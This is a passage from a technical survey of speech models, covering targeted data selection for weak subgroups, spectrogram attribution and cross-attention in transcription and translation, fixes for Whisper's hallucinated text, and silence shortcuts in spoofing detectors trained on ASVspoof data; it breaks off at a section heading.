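Targeted recordings beat random ones by 4.0, 2.1 and 2.5 percentage points of accuracy and by 0.8 points of WER. They were barely better overall than recordings the model had misclassified or mistranscribed, but they helped the worst subgroup more. The next table shows how far that subgroup was behind the whole test set, in percentage points.

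| Dataset | No new data | Random recordings | Recordings the model got wrong | Weakest two subgroups | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Speech Commands | 70.1 | 52.2 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 53.2 |
| ITALIC | 47.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 31.8 | 47.5 |
| IEMOCAP | 44.8 | 42.4 | 40.8 | 33.7 | 41.1 |
| LibriSpeech (WER) | 26.1 | 17.7 | 17.1 | 9.5 | 14.7 |

Choosing the recordings that the model gets wrong requires labels for the whole pool, and some of the chosen recordings will be mislabeled. A description such as "older men who speak fast" can guide which new recordings to make.

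Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Preserving Data Selection for Bias Mitigation in Speech Models*, choose recordings without needing to know the age or gender of new speakers. They train a second model to recognise recordings from the weak subgroups, using features such as the speech model's internal representation, its output probabilities and the speaking rate. With 223 recordings chosen this way, the error rate on Fluent Speech Commands fell from 8.42% to 5.17%, compared with 4.46% when they used the demographic data.

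The size of the advantage over random selection is less certain than the tables suggest. In the 2024 study, 226 random recordings lowered the error rate on Fluent Speech Commands from 8.42% to 7.44%, but in the privacy study 223 random recordings raised it to 9.19%. With the worst three subgroups instead of two, random selection gave higher accuracy in the 2024 study (94.13% compared with 93.62%). Surprisingly, 226 recordings also helped more than the whole pool of 4,606 that contained them. Koudounas and colleagues argue that extra data for groups the model already handles well can harm the others.

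The LibriSpeech figures conflict too. Both 2025 papers report a WER of 7.14% for random selection and 6.31% for subgroup selection, but the first reports these for K = 2, with 6,715 added recordings, and the second for K = 5, with 12,026. The second paper reports 7.96% and 7.22% for K = 2. Subgroup selection has the lower WER in both papers, but the claim that a third of the pool worked as well as all of it depends on which paper's figures are correct.

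All the added recordings came from the same collections as the training data. If a subgroup does badly because of its microphones or wrong labels, more recordings from the same source may have the same fault. One of the weakest subgroups in Fluent Speech Commands consisted of commands to activate music, regardless of who spoke them. Listening to a few of the misclassified recordings in such a group and checking their labels takes much less work than recording new speakers.

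## Explaining errors in transcription and translation

Knowing that a transcription model does badly on a group of speakers doesn't explain how a particular wrong word got into a transcript. Attributions can help with that, but text is harder to explain than a class label. A classifier gives one answer, so one set of scores is enough. A transcription or translation model usually writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using the probabilities

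P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X)

where X is the recording and y₁ to yᵢ₋₁ are the tokens it has already written. Each token has its own attribution, so a sentence of 20 tokens has 20.

Some errors come from earlier tokens. If a model writes "plain" for "plane", it may get the next word wrong too, even if the speaker pronounced it clearly. Explanation methods usually keep the earlier tokens fixed while they alter the audio, which isolates the direct effect of the sound on one token. Their scores therefore leave out any effect the audio had through an earlier mistake, so it makes sense to start with the first wrong word in a sentence.

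The decoder, the part of the network that writes the text, can also keep writing when it receives very little sound. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) masked 30% of the audio in a speech dataset and transcribed it with the small version of Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model. Of the 51,797 insertions in the transcripts, 86% were repetition loops. Loops made up less than 2% of the insertions from wav2vec 2.0, which ran without a language model.

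### From stretches of time to patches of sound

Wu and colleagues, who tested LIME on phonemes, explain transcripts by altering parts of the waveform and checking how the output changes. They applied this method to two recognisers, DeepSpeech and Sphinx, which take spectrograms and cepstral coefficients as input. The resulting scores cover only time, and Fucci and colleagues object that such explanations omit frequency, although both recognisers receive information about it.

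Fucci's team then developed SPES (2024), which scores patches of the spectrogram. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, describe the procedure:

1. Group neighbouring points of the spectrogram that have similar energy into patches, at three levels of detail (400, 500 and 600 patches per second). A patch may cover part of a vowel or some background noise.
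2. Set each patch to zero with a probability of 0.5 and run the model with the same earlier tokens.
3. Measure how much the probabilities for the next token have changed, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ P(v) × log [P(v) / P̃(v)]. The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and P and P̃ are its probabilities before and after masking.
4. Repeat this 20,000 times and combine the results into a score for each patch.

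The divergence is never negative, so a high score shows that a patch affected the choice of token, but not whether it made that token more or less likely. A noise that nearly prevented the model from choosing the correct word could score as highly as the vowel that led the model to choose it.

### Why "curiosa" instead of "curioso"

To debug an error, a developer usually wants to know why the model wrote one word instead of another. *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) adapts SPES to answer this question for speech translation. In one example, a speaker says "I was curious about that, too". The English words don't indicate the speaker's gender, but an Italian translator has to choose between "curiosa" (feminine) and "curioso" (masculine).

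Let p(t) be the probability of the word the model chose and p(f) that of the alternative, with p̃ for the probabilities after masking. Research on written text mostly uses the difference score:

[p(t) − p̃(t)] − [p(f) − p̃(f)]

Conti and colleagues instead use a relative score:

p(t) / [p(t) + p(f)] − p̃(t) / [p̃(t) + p̃(f)]

Suppose the model gives "curiosa" a probability of 0.80 and "curioso" 0.02. Masking patch A makes the word hard to recognise, while masking patch B removes a cue to the speaker's gender.

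| Patch masked | "curiosa" | "curioso" | Difference score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.35 |

The difference score ranks A first because the probability of "curiosa" fell so far, but A has no effect on the choice between the two forms. The relative score picks out B. In the English-to-French data, maps based on the difference score had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary, non-contrastive maps, compared with 0.33 for maps based on the relative score.

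The probabilities have to refer to whole words, and multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens is not enough, because the tokens for the Italian "professore" (masculine) can also begin "professoressa" (feminine). Conti and colleagues therefore include the probability that a new word or a punctuation mark comes next.

They tested the maps by deleting the highest-scoring parts of the spectrogram. With the difference score, the translator still produced the masculine or the feminine form in less than 20% of cases after 2% of the spectrogram was deleted. With the relative score, it still did so in more than 30% of cases after 20% was deleted. When it still produced one of the two forms, deleting the top 5% changed over 70% of feminine words to masculine, while the share of masculine words that changed to feminine levelled off at about 30%.

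Conti and colleagues suggest that the translator uses the masculine by default and needs a strong cue to choose the feminine. If so, deleting almost any informative part of the voice could turn feminine words masculine, and the 70% is meaningful only when compared with the result of deleting equally large parts at random.

The maps show where in the spectrogram the relevant sound lies, but Conti and colleagues leave identifying its vocal cues to future work. Pitch is an obvious candidate. Fucci and colleagues cite a study of gender classifiers in which the lower frequencies, typically associated with pitch, had higher attribution scores.

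People disagree about whether a translation model should use any vocal cue to choose between masculine and feminine forms for a speaker. Using one makes translations more accurate overall, but Conti and colleagues warn that transgender speakers and people with vocal impairments may get worse translations if their voices don't match what the model associates with their gender. The test data also contain only masculine and feminine forms, so a higher score doesn't measure improvement for speakers who use neither. Asking the speaker or using a neutral phrase would avoid relying on the voice.

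### What attention maps leave out

SPES is slow. Papi and colleagues needed about 27 hours on one graphics processor to explain their smallest model's transcripts of roughly three hours of English speech, although producing them took only two and a half minutes. Many developers instead look at cross-attention, which the model computes anyway. The encoder turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors, and for each new token, the decoder gives every vector a weight. A large weight seems to indicate the moment the token came from, and some software uses these weights to timestamp words.

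Papi and colleagues compared the weights with SPES maps for three models that transcribe English, two of which also transcribe Italian and translate between the languages. The weights of a single attention head, one of several in each layer, were a poor guide to the SPES maps. In the smallest model, correlations for single heads ranged from −0.02 to 0.52, while weights averaged over the last layer's heads had a correlation of 0.59. The table shows the correlations for weights averaged over all heads and layers, for the tasks with the highest and lowest agreement.

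| Task | Correlation with SPES maps of the input | Correlation with maps of the encoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing English | 0.58 to 0.63 | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| Translating Italian into English | 0.49 | 0.52 to 0.63 |

The second column is higher because the encoder mixes information from different moments. A vector at one position can contain information about an earlier or later sound, so a large weight at that position can point to the wrong part of the recording.

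Papi and colleagues conclude that, across all the tasks, cross-attention accounts for 49% to 63% of the input's relevance and at best 52% to 75% of the encoder output's. These percentages are correlations expressed as shares. The proportion of variance two maps share is the square of their correlation, which is about 24% to 40% for the input and 27% to 57% for the encoder output, so it is generous to describe cross-attention as "half an explanation".

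SPES may be wrong too, so they deleted the parts of the input that each method ranked as most important and measured how quickly the transcript got worse. Cross-attention scored 41.2, SPES maps reduced to time alone scored 52.9 and full SPES maps scored 91.3 (higher is better). SPES may have an advantage in this test because, like SHAP, it is based on masking. Still, the gap between the two versions of SPES is larger than the gap between cross-attention and time-only SPES, so attention maps probably fall short mainly because they lack frequency information. A developer can use averaged attention to find roughly when a word was spoken, but not to distinguish a voice from a hum at the same moment, and a low weight doesn't rule out a cue.

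### When the model can also see the speaker's lips

Some recognisers take video of the speaker's lips along with the audio, which should help when the audio is noisy. Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026), in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, used Shapley values to measure how much six such models rely on each source. The players are the audio and video features, and the payout is the log-probability of each token. If φ is the value of one feature for one token, the audio share is

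Σ |φ| over audio features / Σ |φ| over all features

As the noise increased, the models relied more on the video. But even at a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 decibels, where the noise has ten times the power of the speech, the audio share was 38% to 46%. Cappellazzo and colleagues had expected much less and call this a persistent audio bias.

The audio share counts helpful and harmful influence alike. If two audio features have values of 0.4 and −0.3 and the only video feature has 0.5, the audio share is 58%, although the audio adds only 0.1 overall. A high share can therefore mean that the model still gets useful information from noisy audio, or that the noise is disrupting its output. Comparing the word error rate with and without the noisy audio would help distinguish these cases. In clean conditions, removing the audio features raised the error rate by one to two orders of magnitude for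 most of the models. The two models whose training included lip-reading without audio performed better, so a model may keep relying on noisy audio partly because it never learned to work without it.

### Text that nobody spoke

Whisper often writes text when a recording contains no speech. A likely cause is its training data, 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, which may have paired silence, noise or music with unrelated text. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) cites an earlier study of people with aphasia, a language disorder, in which about 1% of transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. Invented text was more common for speakers with longer pauses.

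Input attributions are poorly suited to explaining why Whisper outputs text for audio that contains no speech. They compare the recording with a masked version, but if the mask is silence, Whisper is likely to output text for that too. In Zolkepli's tests, the large-v3 version output text for all 42 clips of silence or room tone. If Whisper outputs "so" for both a recording of an air conditioner and silence, comparing the two doesn't show why it output a word at all.

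Researchers can instead explain the output by the network's internal components. They switch off a component, such as an attention head, and see how the output changes. This indicates where in the network to intervene, but not which sound in the recording triggered the text. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) used this approach on Whisper's repetition loops. Changing the cross-attention greatly reduced the loops, and changing just one of the decoder's 640 cross-attention heads had a strong effect. Changing self-attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones, had no measurable effect.

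In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) studied invented text instead of loops and found that self-attention did matter. They ran large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 short clips of city sounds, and counted any output as an error. They then switched off the decoder's self-attention heads by number, from 0 to 19. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together lowered the error rate from 99.97% to 24.10%, so they attribute over 75% of the invented text to 3 of 20 heads. But each of the 32 decoder layers has its own 20 heads, and the repair covered heads 1, 6 and 11 in every layer, or 96 of 640 heads.

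The heads also don't contribute separately. Switching off heads 1 and 11 left more invented text than switching off head 1 alone.

To repair the model, Wang and colleagues trained only these heads on 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. They measured the effect on ordinary transcription with the two LibriSpeech test sets, "clean" and the harder "other".

| Change to Whisper | Non-speech clips with text | WER, clean | WER, other |
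|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Three heads switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Three heads trained, 5 epochs | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Whole decoder trained, 3 epochs | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

Training the three heads removed most of the invented text and raised the word error rate by only 0.07 and 0.06 percentage points. Many of the original errors were minor, since Whisper had transcribed 55.2% of the clips as "so". But outputs longer than five tokens also fell, from 742 to 91.

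### Whether the location mattered

The comparison with the whole decoder shows that training fewer parameters does less damage. It doesn't show that these three heads were the right ones to train, because no other set of three was trained for comparison. In *The Null Token Knows*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control on Whisper small. They trained different parts of the network until it produced no words for any of 630 non-speech clips.

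| Part trained | Parameters | Training steps needed | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Not applicable | 5.11% |
| Three heads, as in Calm-Whisper | 590,208 | 50 | 5.78% |
| Random selection | 95,232 | 300 | 5.2% |
| Output weights of the end-of-transcript token | 768 | 50 | 5.11% |

Training three heads again suppressed the invented text, though on a different model and with a larger rise in WER. Training a random selection of parameters also suppressed it. The heads in large-v3 may still help produce the invented text, but suppressing it by training them is not evidence that they do, because training parameters in many parts of the network can have the same effect.

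Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, reduced hallucinations without training Whisper or changing the decoder. They shifted a few features in the encoder's last layer, which lowered the hallucination rate for large-v3 on UrbanSound8K from 95.98% to 30.68%. The WER on clean LibriSpeech rose only from 2.11% to 2.38%, but the character error rate on one Chinese test set rose from 9.29% to 42.87%. For comparison, they list Calm-Whisper's published rate of 15.51%, which they did not replicate. They define an error differently for their own rates, using Whisper's internal speech and confidence scores.

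### Silence at the wrong time

LibriSpeech's audiobooks are a weak test of whether a repaired model omits speech that is hard to hear. In a test on new recordings, Borodin and colleagues found that training the end-of-transcript weights lowered the share of non-speech clips for which the model produced text from 91.7% to 3.3%. But the model also missed more spoken words, 33.05 per minute compared with 1.58 before. It returned nothing for 8.0% of clean speech clips, 42.7% of very noisy ones and 38.7% of those with accented speech. Calm-Whisper could have a similar problem that its LibriSpeech results don't show.

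Zolkepli argues that training a model on non-speech makes it output less text but doesn't teach it to recognise when nobody is speaking. He proposes adding synthetic recordings of the phrases Whisper tends to hallucinate, such as "thank you for watching", to the training data with correct transcripts. He fine-tuned large-v3 with and without these recordings in 33 configurations. The table shows the configuration he considers best.

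| Version of Whisper | Voice-free clips with words | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 69.8% |
| Fine-tuned without the phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% |
| Fine-tuned with the phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% |

The phrases in the recovery test were also synthetic, so part of the gain may come from the model adapting to synthetic voices. The average character error rate across 58 languages still rose, from 0.305 to 0.398. But in most configurations, adding the phrases reduced the invented text and improved recovery.

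Zolkepli's results also make it harder to tell where in Whisper these errors arise. When he used the synthetic phrases but trained only small additions to the attention layers, Whisper still wrote words for 76% to 91% of the voice-free clips. When he also adapted the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, the rate fell to between 24% and 81%. He did not test Calm-Whisper, and he used different training data and clips, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

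A developer can also leave Whisper unchanged and put a speech detector in front of it. In Borodin and colleagues' tests, one detector reduced the share of non-speech clips for which Whisper small produced text to 1.3% while rejecting at most 10% of the speech clips, though they had already used those clips while developing their methods. Detectors vary, and Wang and colleagues cite another that was only 61% accurate on a collection of environmental sounds.

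## Whether removing the cue works better than adding data

The repairs to Whisper targeted a fault that users could see in the transcripts. A spoofing detector's reliance on silence is harder to notice, and many developers never look for it. Instead, they train on more data, add random noise and echo, and start from a large pre-trained speech network, hoping that a cue that predicts the label in one dataset won't do so in the others.

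### What broader training can achieve

Suppose every genuine recording in a dataset starts with a pause and no fake does. If a second dataset of the same size has the opposite pattern, the pause predicts the label correctly in only half of the combined data, so training favours other evidence. This works even if nobody knows about the pause. But if the second dataset has the same pattern as the first, the pause remains as good a predictor as before.

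Self-supervised front ends, such as wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, may also help. Developers first train these networks on large amounts of unlabelled speech, so this pre-training can't link silence to the label "spoofed". The networks can still learn that link when developers adapt them to spoofing detection.

The ASVspoof 5 challenge provides good evidence for adding data. Teams could use only the official data in the closed condition, while the open condition also allowed pre-trained networks and outside data. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) report in *ASVspoof 5* that the best EER was 8.61% in the closed condition and 2.59% in the open one. The team that achieved 2.59% had an EER of 14.33% in the closed condition. The organisers had trimmed the silence at the ends of the test recordings, so the improvement is unlikely to come from that cue. The five best open systems all used a pre-trained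 network, and only one team listed silence trimming among its training steps.

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked at a much larger scale in *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection*, training self-supervised networks on over 56,000 hours of genuine speech and 18,000 hours of speech with various artefacts, in more than 100 languages. They report that the networks were already robust to unfamiliar fakes, and outperformed existing detectors after further training on a recent deepfake dataset.

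In *ASVspoof 5*, a later paper on the challenge results, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) trained one detector with a wav2vec front end on different combinations of ASVspoof data. The table gives some of the detector's EERs. For the last column, they pooled the scores from 14 test sets and applied a single threshold.

| Training data | In-the-Wild | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | All 14 sets pooled |
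|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10.68% | 6.35% | 10.86% | 21.84% |
| 5 | 2.50% | 8.13% | 10.55% | 15.20% |
| 2015 and 2019 | 10.93% | 5.11% | 13.51% | 23.15% |
| 2015 and 5 | 2.01% | 8.83% | 12.18% | 12.65% |
| 2019 and 5 | 2.54% | 5.54% | 9.06% | 13.85% |
| 2015, 2019 and 5 | 3.06% | 3.89% | 11.67% | 14.09% |

Adding ASVspoof 5 to the 2019 data cut the EER on In-the-Wild from 10.68% to 2.54%, without anyone identifying a cue. But ASVspoof 5 alone did just as well on that test set, and training on all three datasets gave a worse pooled result than training without the 2019 data. The choice of data evidently matters more than the amount. *Exploring the Scale and Diversity of Speech Anti-spoofing Datasets* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Performance improved and then declined as the random training samples grew, and the variety of synthesis methods mattered more than the amount of data.

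Good results on one benchmark also did not carry over to others. Four of the teams with the best open systems tested them on 3,000 genuine and 3,000 spoofed recordings sampled from each of several datasets. The systems' EERs were between 3.3% and 4.3% on ASVspoof 5, but above 10% in 19 of the 20 tests on five other datasets. The system trained with silence trimming did best of the four on one of those five datasets and worst on two.

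### How ASVspoof 5 treated its own cues

Earlier ASVspoof datasets of synthetic speech relied mainly on studio recordings of about 100 people. ASVspoof 5 uses audiobook recordings that nearly 2,000 volunteers made at home or in an office with their own equipment. The fakes come from 32 attack algorithms, and the training, development and evaluation sets share no speakers or attacks.

More varied recordings don't remove the cues that synthesis software adds. In their paper on the ASVspoof 5 database, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2025) identified five potential shortcuts: peak amplitude, leading non-speech duration, trailing non-speech duration, total duration and average energy. Two of the attacks they plotted always scaled the peak amplitude to 1, and in another, speech tended to start sooner than in recordings of people.

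They processed both genuine and spoofed recordings as follows:

1. Scale the waveform so that its peak is 1.
2. Pick a random point in the leading non-speech and discard everything before it. Do the same in reverse at the end.
3. Draw a duration between 4 and 10 seconds at random and keep a continuous piece of that length.

In step 2, the probability of picking sample n is

Pr(n) = exp(−|xₙ|) / Σ exp(−|xᵢ|)

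where the sum runs over the non-speech stretch. Quiet samples are more likely, but only slightly. A sample with an amplitude of 0.05 is still 95% as likely as one with an amplitude of zero, so in a quiet stretch the cut falls almost anywhere, and about half of the stretch survives on average. The 2024 challenge paper describes these segments as removed, which is a simplification. What matters for the shortcut is that the two classes end up alike, and the distributions of all five properties in the evaluation set were nearly identical afterwards.

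The organisers processed the development and evaluation sets but left the training set unprocessed to encourage methods that find relevant cues despite the shortcuts. A detector trained on the unprocessed recordings may therefore rely on silence. It should do worse on the processed development set, but that set also contains new attacks, so a developer can't tell from a poor result alone whether the cause is the reliance on silence or the new attacks.

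Adding the ASVspoof 5 training set to an older one may add more examples of the old shortcuts instead of diluting them. Wang and colleagues (2026) even argue for uniform training data, because a detector is more likely to learn traces of synthesis than incidental differences in equipment if all the genuine recordings come from similar conditions. They recommend varying the evaluation data instead.

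### A causal graph of a fake recording

The closest available test of targeted removal against general augmentation and more data comes from Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*. They start from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. The source of the speech, M, is either a human vocal tract or a synthesis system, and it determines the true label S. Three kinds of influence then shape the waveform x:

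- Z, the traces inherent in synthesis, such as phase errors from the component that generates the waveform
- C_d, accidental traces of a particular production pipeline, such as a short opening silence or a fixed peak level
- C_i, channel effects unrelated to M, such as a telephone codec.

The detector turns x into an internal representation Ẑ and then a decision. Ideally, Ẑ depends on the recording only through Z. A shortcut exists when the accidental trace C_d is associated with the label in the training data and Ẑ still depends on C_d when Z is held constant. M causes both the label and C_d, so this is a confound in the narrow, causal sense.

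Domain shift, by contrast, corresponds to a change in C_i between training and use. Rubio and colleagues found that codecs reduced performance by similar amounts across detectors with different training recipes, while the effect of added silence varied widely between them.

To check the association with the label, they measured 11 acoustic properties and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the genuine and spoofed distributions P and Q:

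JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ A) + ½ KL(Q ‖ A), with A = (P + Q) / 2

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. JSD is zero when the distributions are identical and highest when they don't overlap. In ASVspoof 2019, the non-speech properties strongly separated the classes in both the training and evaluation sets. In the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set, the classes barely differed in these properties. But adding the ASVspoof 5 training set to the 2019 one made the classes easier to separate by non-speech and by some measures of energy, as expected from the unprocessed files.

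The dependence of Ẑ on C_d is harder to test because nobody can directly change a pipeline trace in a finished file, so Rubio and colleagues alter the waveform instead. They argue that adding silence changes C_d but can't remove the traces of synthesis from the speech. Adding silence also preserves any evidence in the existing pauses, which trimming could remove.

### Four seconds of silence

All their detectors use XLS-R, a self-supervised network with 300 million parameters, and the same classifier. They used RawBoost's random distortions for general augmentation. Their mixed recipe adds non-speech trimming, echo, background noise, codec simulation and time masking to RawBoost. It applies each step with a fixed probability and leaves 20% of the recordings unchanged. With each recipe, they trained one detector on ASVspoof 2019 alone and another on ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5 together.

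They measured performance with a detection cost function, which weights the two kinds of error differently. In the ASVspoof 5 version, the cost at threshold τ is

DCF(τ) = β × FRR(τ) + FAR(τ), with β = C_miss × (1 − π) / (C_fa × π)

C_miss is the cost of rejecting a genuine recording, C_fa is the cost of accepting a fake, and π is the assumed proportion of fakes. With costs of 1 and 10 and a proportion of 5%, β is 1.90. Accepting every recording gives a cost of 1, so a useful detector has to stay below that. Rubio and colleagues took their costs and proportion from the ASVspoof 2019 protocol. They chose the threshold that gave the lowest cost on unaltered recordings and kept it fixed. The relative degradation is

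δ = (DCF after the change − DCF before) / DCF before

Rubio and colleagues then added four seconds of zeros to the start of each fake in the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set. For the detector trained on the 2019 data with general augmentation, δ was 63.73, so its cost was nearly 65 times as high as before. With ASVspoof 5 in the training data, δ was still 15.60. With noise instead of zeros, the two values were 65.95 and 18.83. They conclude that a larger corpus doesn't solve the problem if the new data has the same confound. For the mixed recipe, they report δ values near or below zero and describe the detectors as fully decoupled from the cue.

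The added silence probably did not displace almost all of the original recording, although it was long enough to do so. The detectors take 64,600 samples, or about 4.04 seconds, and the silence fills 64,000 of them. If the program added the silence first and then kept the start of the file, only 0.04 seconds of the original recording would remain. But when every file received the silence, the mixed-recipe detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 had a cost of about 0.18, much lower than a detector could achieve if it received almost nothing but silence. The test is still severe, because the added silence is much longer than the silences in the training data.

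### From ratios to costs

A cost close to zero makes any ratio look dramatic. Multiplying each original cost by 1 + δ gives the cost after the change. For the general and mixed recipes, both trained on ASVspoof 2019, the results are

0.004 × (1 + 63.73) = 0.26

0.203 × (1 + 0.49) = 0.30

The general detector's cost rose much more but was still slightly lower than the mixed detector's. The table below gives costs for all four detectors with leading zeros on the fakes only or on every file. The original costs come from Rubio and colleagues, and the others follow from their values of δ.

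| Recipe and training data | 2019 test, original | Silence on fakes | Silence on all | 2021 test, original | Silence on fakes | Silence on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 2019 | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.302 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Mixed, 2019 | 0.203 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.442 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| General, 2019 and 5 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.277 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Mixed, 2019 and 5 | 0.261 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.481 | 0.41 | 0.87 |

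The shortcut is real. When only the fakes change and the threshold stays fixed, the false rejection rate can't change, so the whole increase in error comes from accepting more fakes. The general detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 went from accepting almost no fakes to about a quarter of them.

Adding ASVspoof 5 didn't remove this weakness, but it helped considerably. It lowered the post-change cost from 0.26 to 0.10, which is lower than either mixed detector's. The ratios of 63.73 and 15.60 don't show how this result compares with trimming. The general detector trained on both datasets beat its mixed counterpart in every column.

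Rubio and colleagues also trained a general detector on ASVspoof 2019 with the weights of the pre-trained XLS-R network fixed. Its cost rose from 0.109 on ordinary files to about 0.26 when the fakes had a long opening silence. Fine-tuning the network had therefore reduced the cost on ordinary files, but it gave no advantage on fakes with the long silence.

The ratios also exaggerate the difference between test sets. For leading noise on the fakes, the general detector's δ fell from 65.95 on ASVspoof 2019 to 0.67 on ASVspoof 2021. Rubio and colleagues link this to the weaker association between silence and the label in the 2021 data, but most of the fall comes from the denominator of δ, which was 0.004 for the 2019 set and 0.302 for the 2021 set. The increase in cost was about 0.26 on the 2019 set and 0.20 on the 2021 set.

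The mixed detectors also still depend partly on silence. When every 2019 test file received silence, the detection cost of the detector trained on both datasets doubled, from 0.261 to 0.52. The cost was lower when only the fakes received silence, so the extra errors came from rejecting genuine recordings. If β is 1.90, the detector rejected about 16 more of every 100 genuine recordings when they received silence too. It seems to treat a long opening silence as a sign of a fake, the opposite of the usual shortcut.

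### A claim based on equal error rates

Rubio and colleagues conclude from their EERs that the mixed recipe lowers accuracy on ASVspoof 2019 but improves robustness on other datasets. The costs on unaltered ASVspoof 2021 recordings don't support this, because the general detector had the lower cost with either training set (0.302 compared with 0.442, and 0.277 compared with 0.481).

The conflict may depend partly on what "robustness" means. Between the 2019 and 2021 tests, the cost rose by 0.298 for the general detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 and by 0.239 for the mixed one. The mixed detector degraded less but still performed worse. The EERs also cover ASVspoof 5, which has no published costs, and the mixed recipe may have done better there.

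The threshold can also make the two measures disagree, because the EER uses a different threshold for each test set, the one at which the two error rates are equal. In an extreme case, the winning system in the open condition of the ASVspoof 5 challenge had an EER of 2.59% but a cost of 1, because it accepted every recording at the organisers' fixed threshold. Its scores lay between 0 and 1, and the threshold was −log(1.90), or about −0.64. The 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues shows that a simple transformation of the scores largely corrects this. Because of this problem, *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports the harmonic mean of the EER and the error rate at a fixed threshold of 0.5. A detector with an EER of 10% and a fixed-threshold error rate of 30% would score 15%.

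Rubio and colleagues acknowledge that the mixed recipe considerably degrades overall performance. It is unclear whether trimming is to blame, because the recipes differ in many ways. For example, general augmentation repeats short files to fill the window, while the mixed recipe extends them with a reflected copy and shifts the result by a random amount, which can itself move the opening silence. The mixed detectors also did worse on ASVspoof 2021, even though the researchers matched the codec simulation to that dataset's conditions, which should have helped. Thirty epochs at a low learning rate may have been too little training for such heavily altered data.

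Elabid and Arar tested trimming alone, without augmentation, in their WavLM Base experiment. Its effect on In-the-Wild depended on the layer. For layers 6, 8 and 9, classifiers trained on trimmed audio made fewer errors even when the test recordings kept their silence. For layers 3 to 5, trimming the test recordings helped only the classifiers trained on trimmed audio. Layer 4 was the best on In-the-Wild, so a developer who trims the training data has reason to trim incoming recordings too. The experiment shows that removing a cue can help on independent data, but it doesn't compare trimming with general augmentation.

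### A loss or a corrected measurement

A detector's error rate can rise after a repair even if it is no worse at recognising synthetic speech, because some of its earlier success may have come from the cue. In that case, the new figure is a more accurate measurement. But a repair can also raise the error rate by removing fair evidence, such as room noise in the pauses, or by making training less effective. Results on the ordinary benchmark aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The same uncertainty applies to the spoofing detectors trained on trimmed recordings in earlier studies.

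When a detector scores worse after a cue is removed, it may have stopped relying on the cue, or the repair may have damaged it. A researcher can check by comparing the old and new detectors on recordings in which the cue carries no information about the label. If the repaired detector does better on these recordings, some of its apparent loss came from no longer using the cue. If it does worse on them too, the repair probably did damage.

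The columns with silence on every file approximate this test. Among the detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 alone, the general one led by about 0.20 on the original 2019 files, but the mixed one led by 0.08 when every file had silence. Much of the general detector's lead therefore seems to have depended on silence. On the 2021 files the two were almost level. But when trained on both sets, the general detector did much better, so the mixed recipe's poor scores can't be dismissed as the result of correcting for silence. Choosing a new threshold for the altered files would show whether the mixed detector could still separate the classes or had only shifted all its scores.

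The ASVspoof organisers built another version of the test by including hidden subsets without non-speech segments in the challenge described in *ASVspoof 2021* (2022). Elabid and Arar note that the top-ranked systems did worse on these subsets, especially on text-to-speech. *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) uses them for evaluation because detectors can't exploit non-speech there. However, a detector trained on trimmed audio has an advantage on these subsets that is unrelated to recognising fakes, because its training recordings also lacked silence.

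A fairer test would give genuine and spoofed files random amounts of silence from the same distribution, within the range found in real recordings. Researchers would train four versions of one detector, covering every combination of with or without trimming and with or without general augmentation, and set each version's threshold on separate data. Repeating the comparison with a larger training set would show whether trimming still helps once the data is more varied. Researchers would also need to test on independent recordings, since a detector could ignore silence and still rely on another spurious cue in the dataset.

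Developers can combine the two approaches. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) trims the silence at both ends and then adds echo to about a third of the recordings. It then crops long clips to four seconds and pads shorter ones with zeros, before adding mild noise to about a fifth of the recordings. If the fakes in a dataset tend to be shorter than the genuine recordings, this padding would give them more silence, and the amount of silence could again predict the label.

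## Training a model to ignore a known cue

Trimming works for silence at the ends of a recording, but it can't remove the speaker's identity, the microphone's response or the length of an answer. A developer who knows about such a cue can instead change the training so that the model gains less from using it. Some methods need the cue's location marked in each recording, while others need a label for each recording, such as the speaker's name or whether the cue is present.

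### Penalising attributions on a marked region

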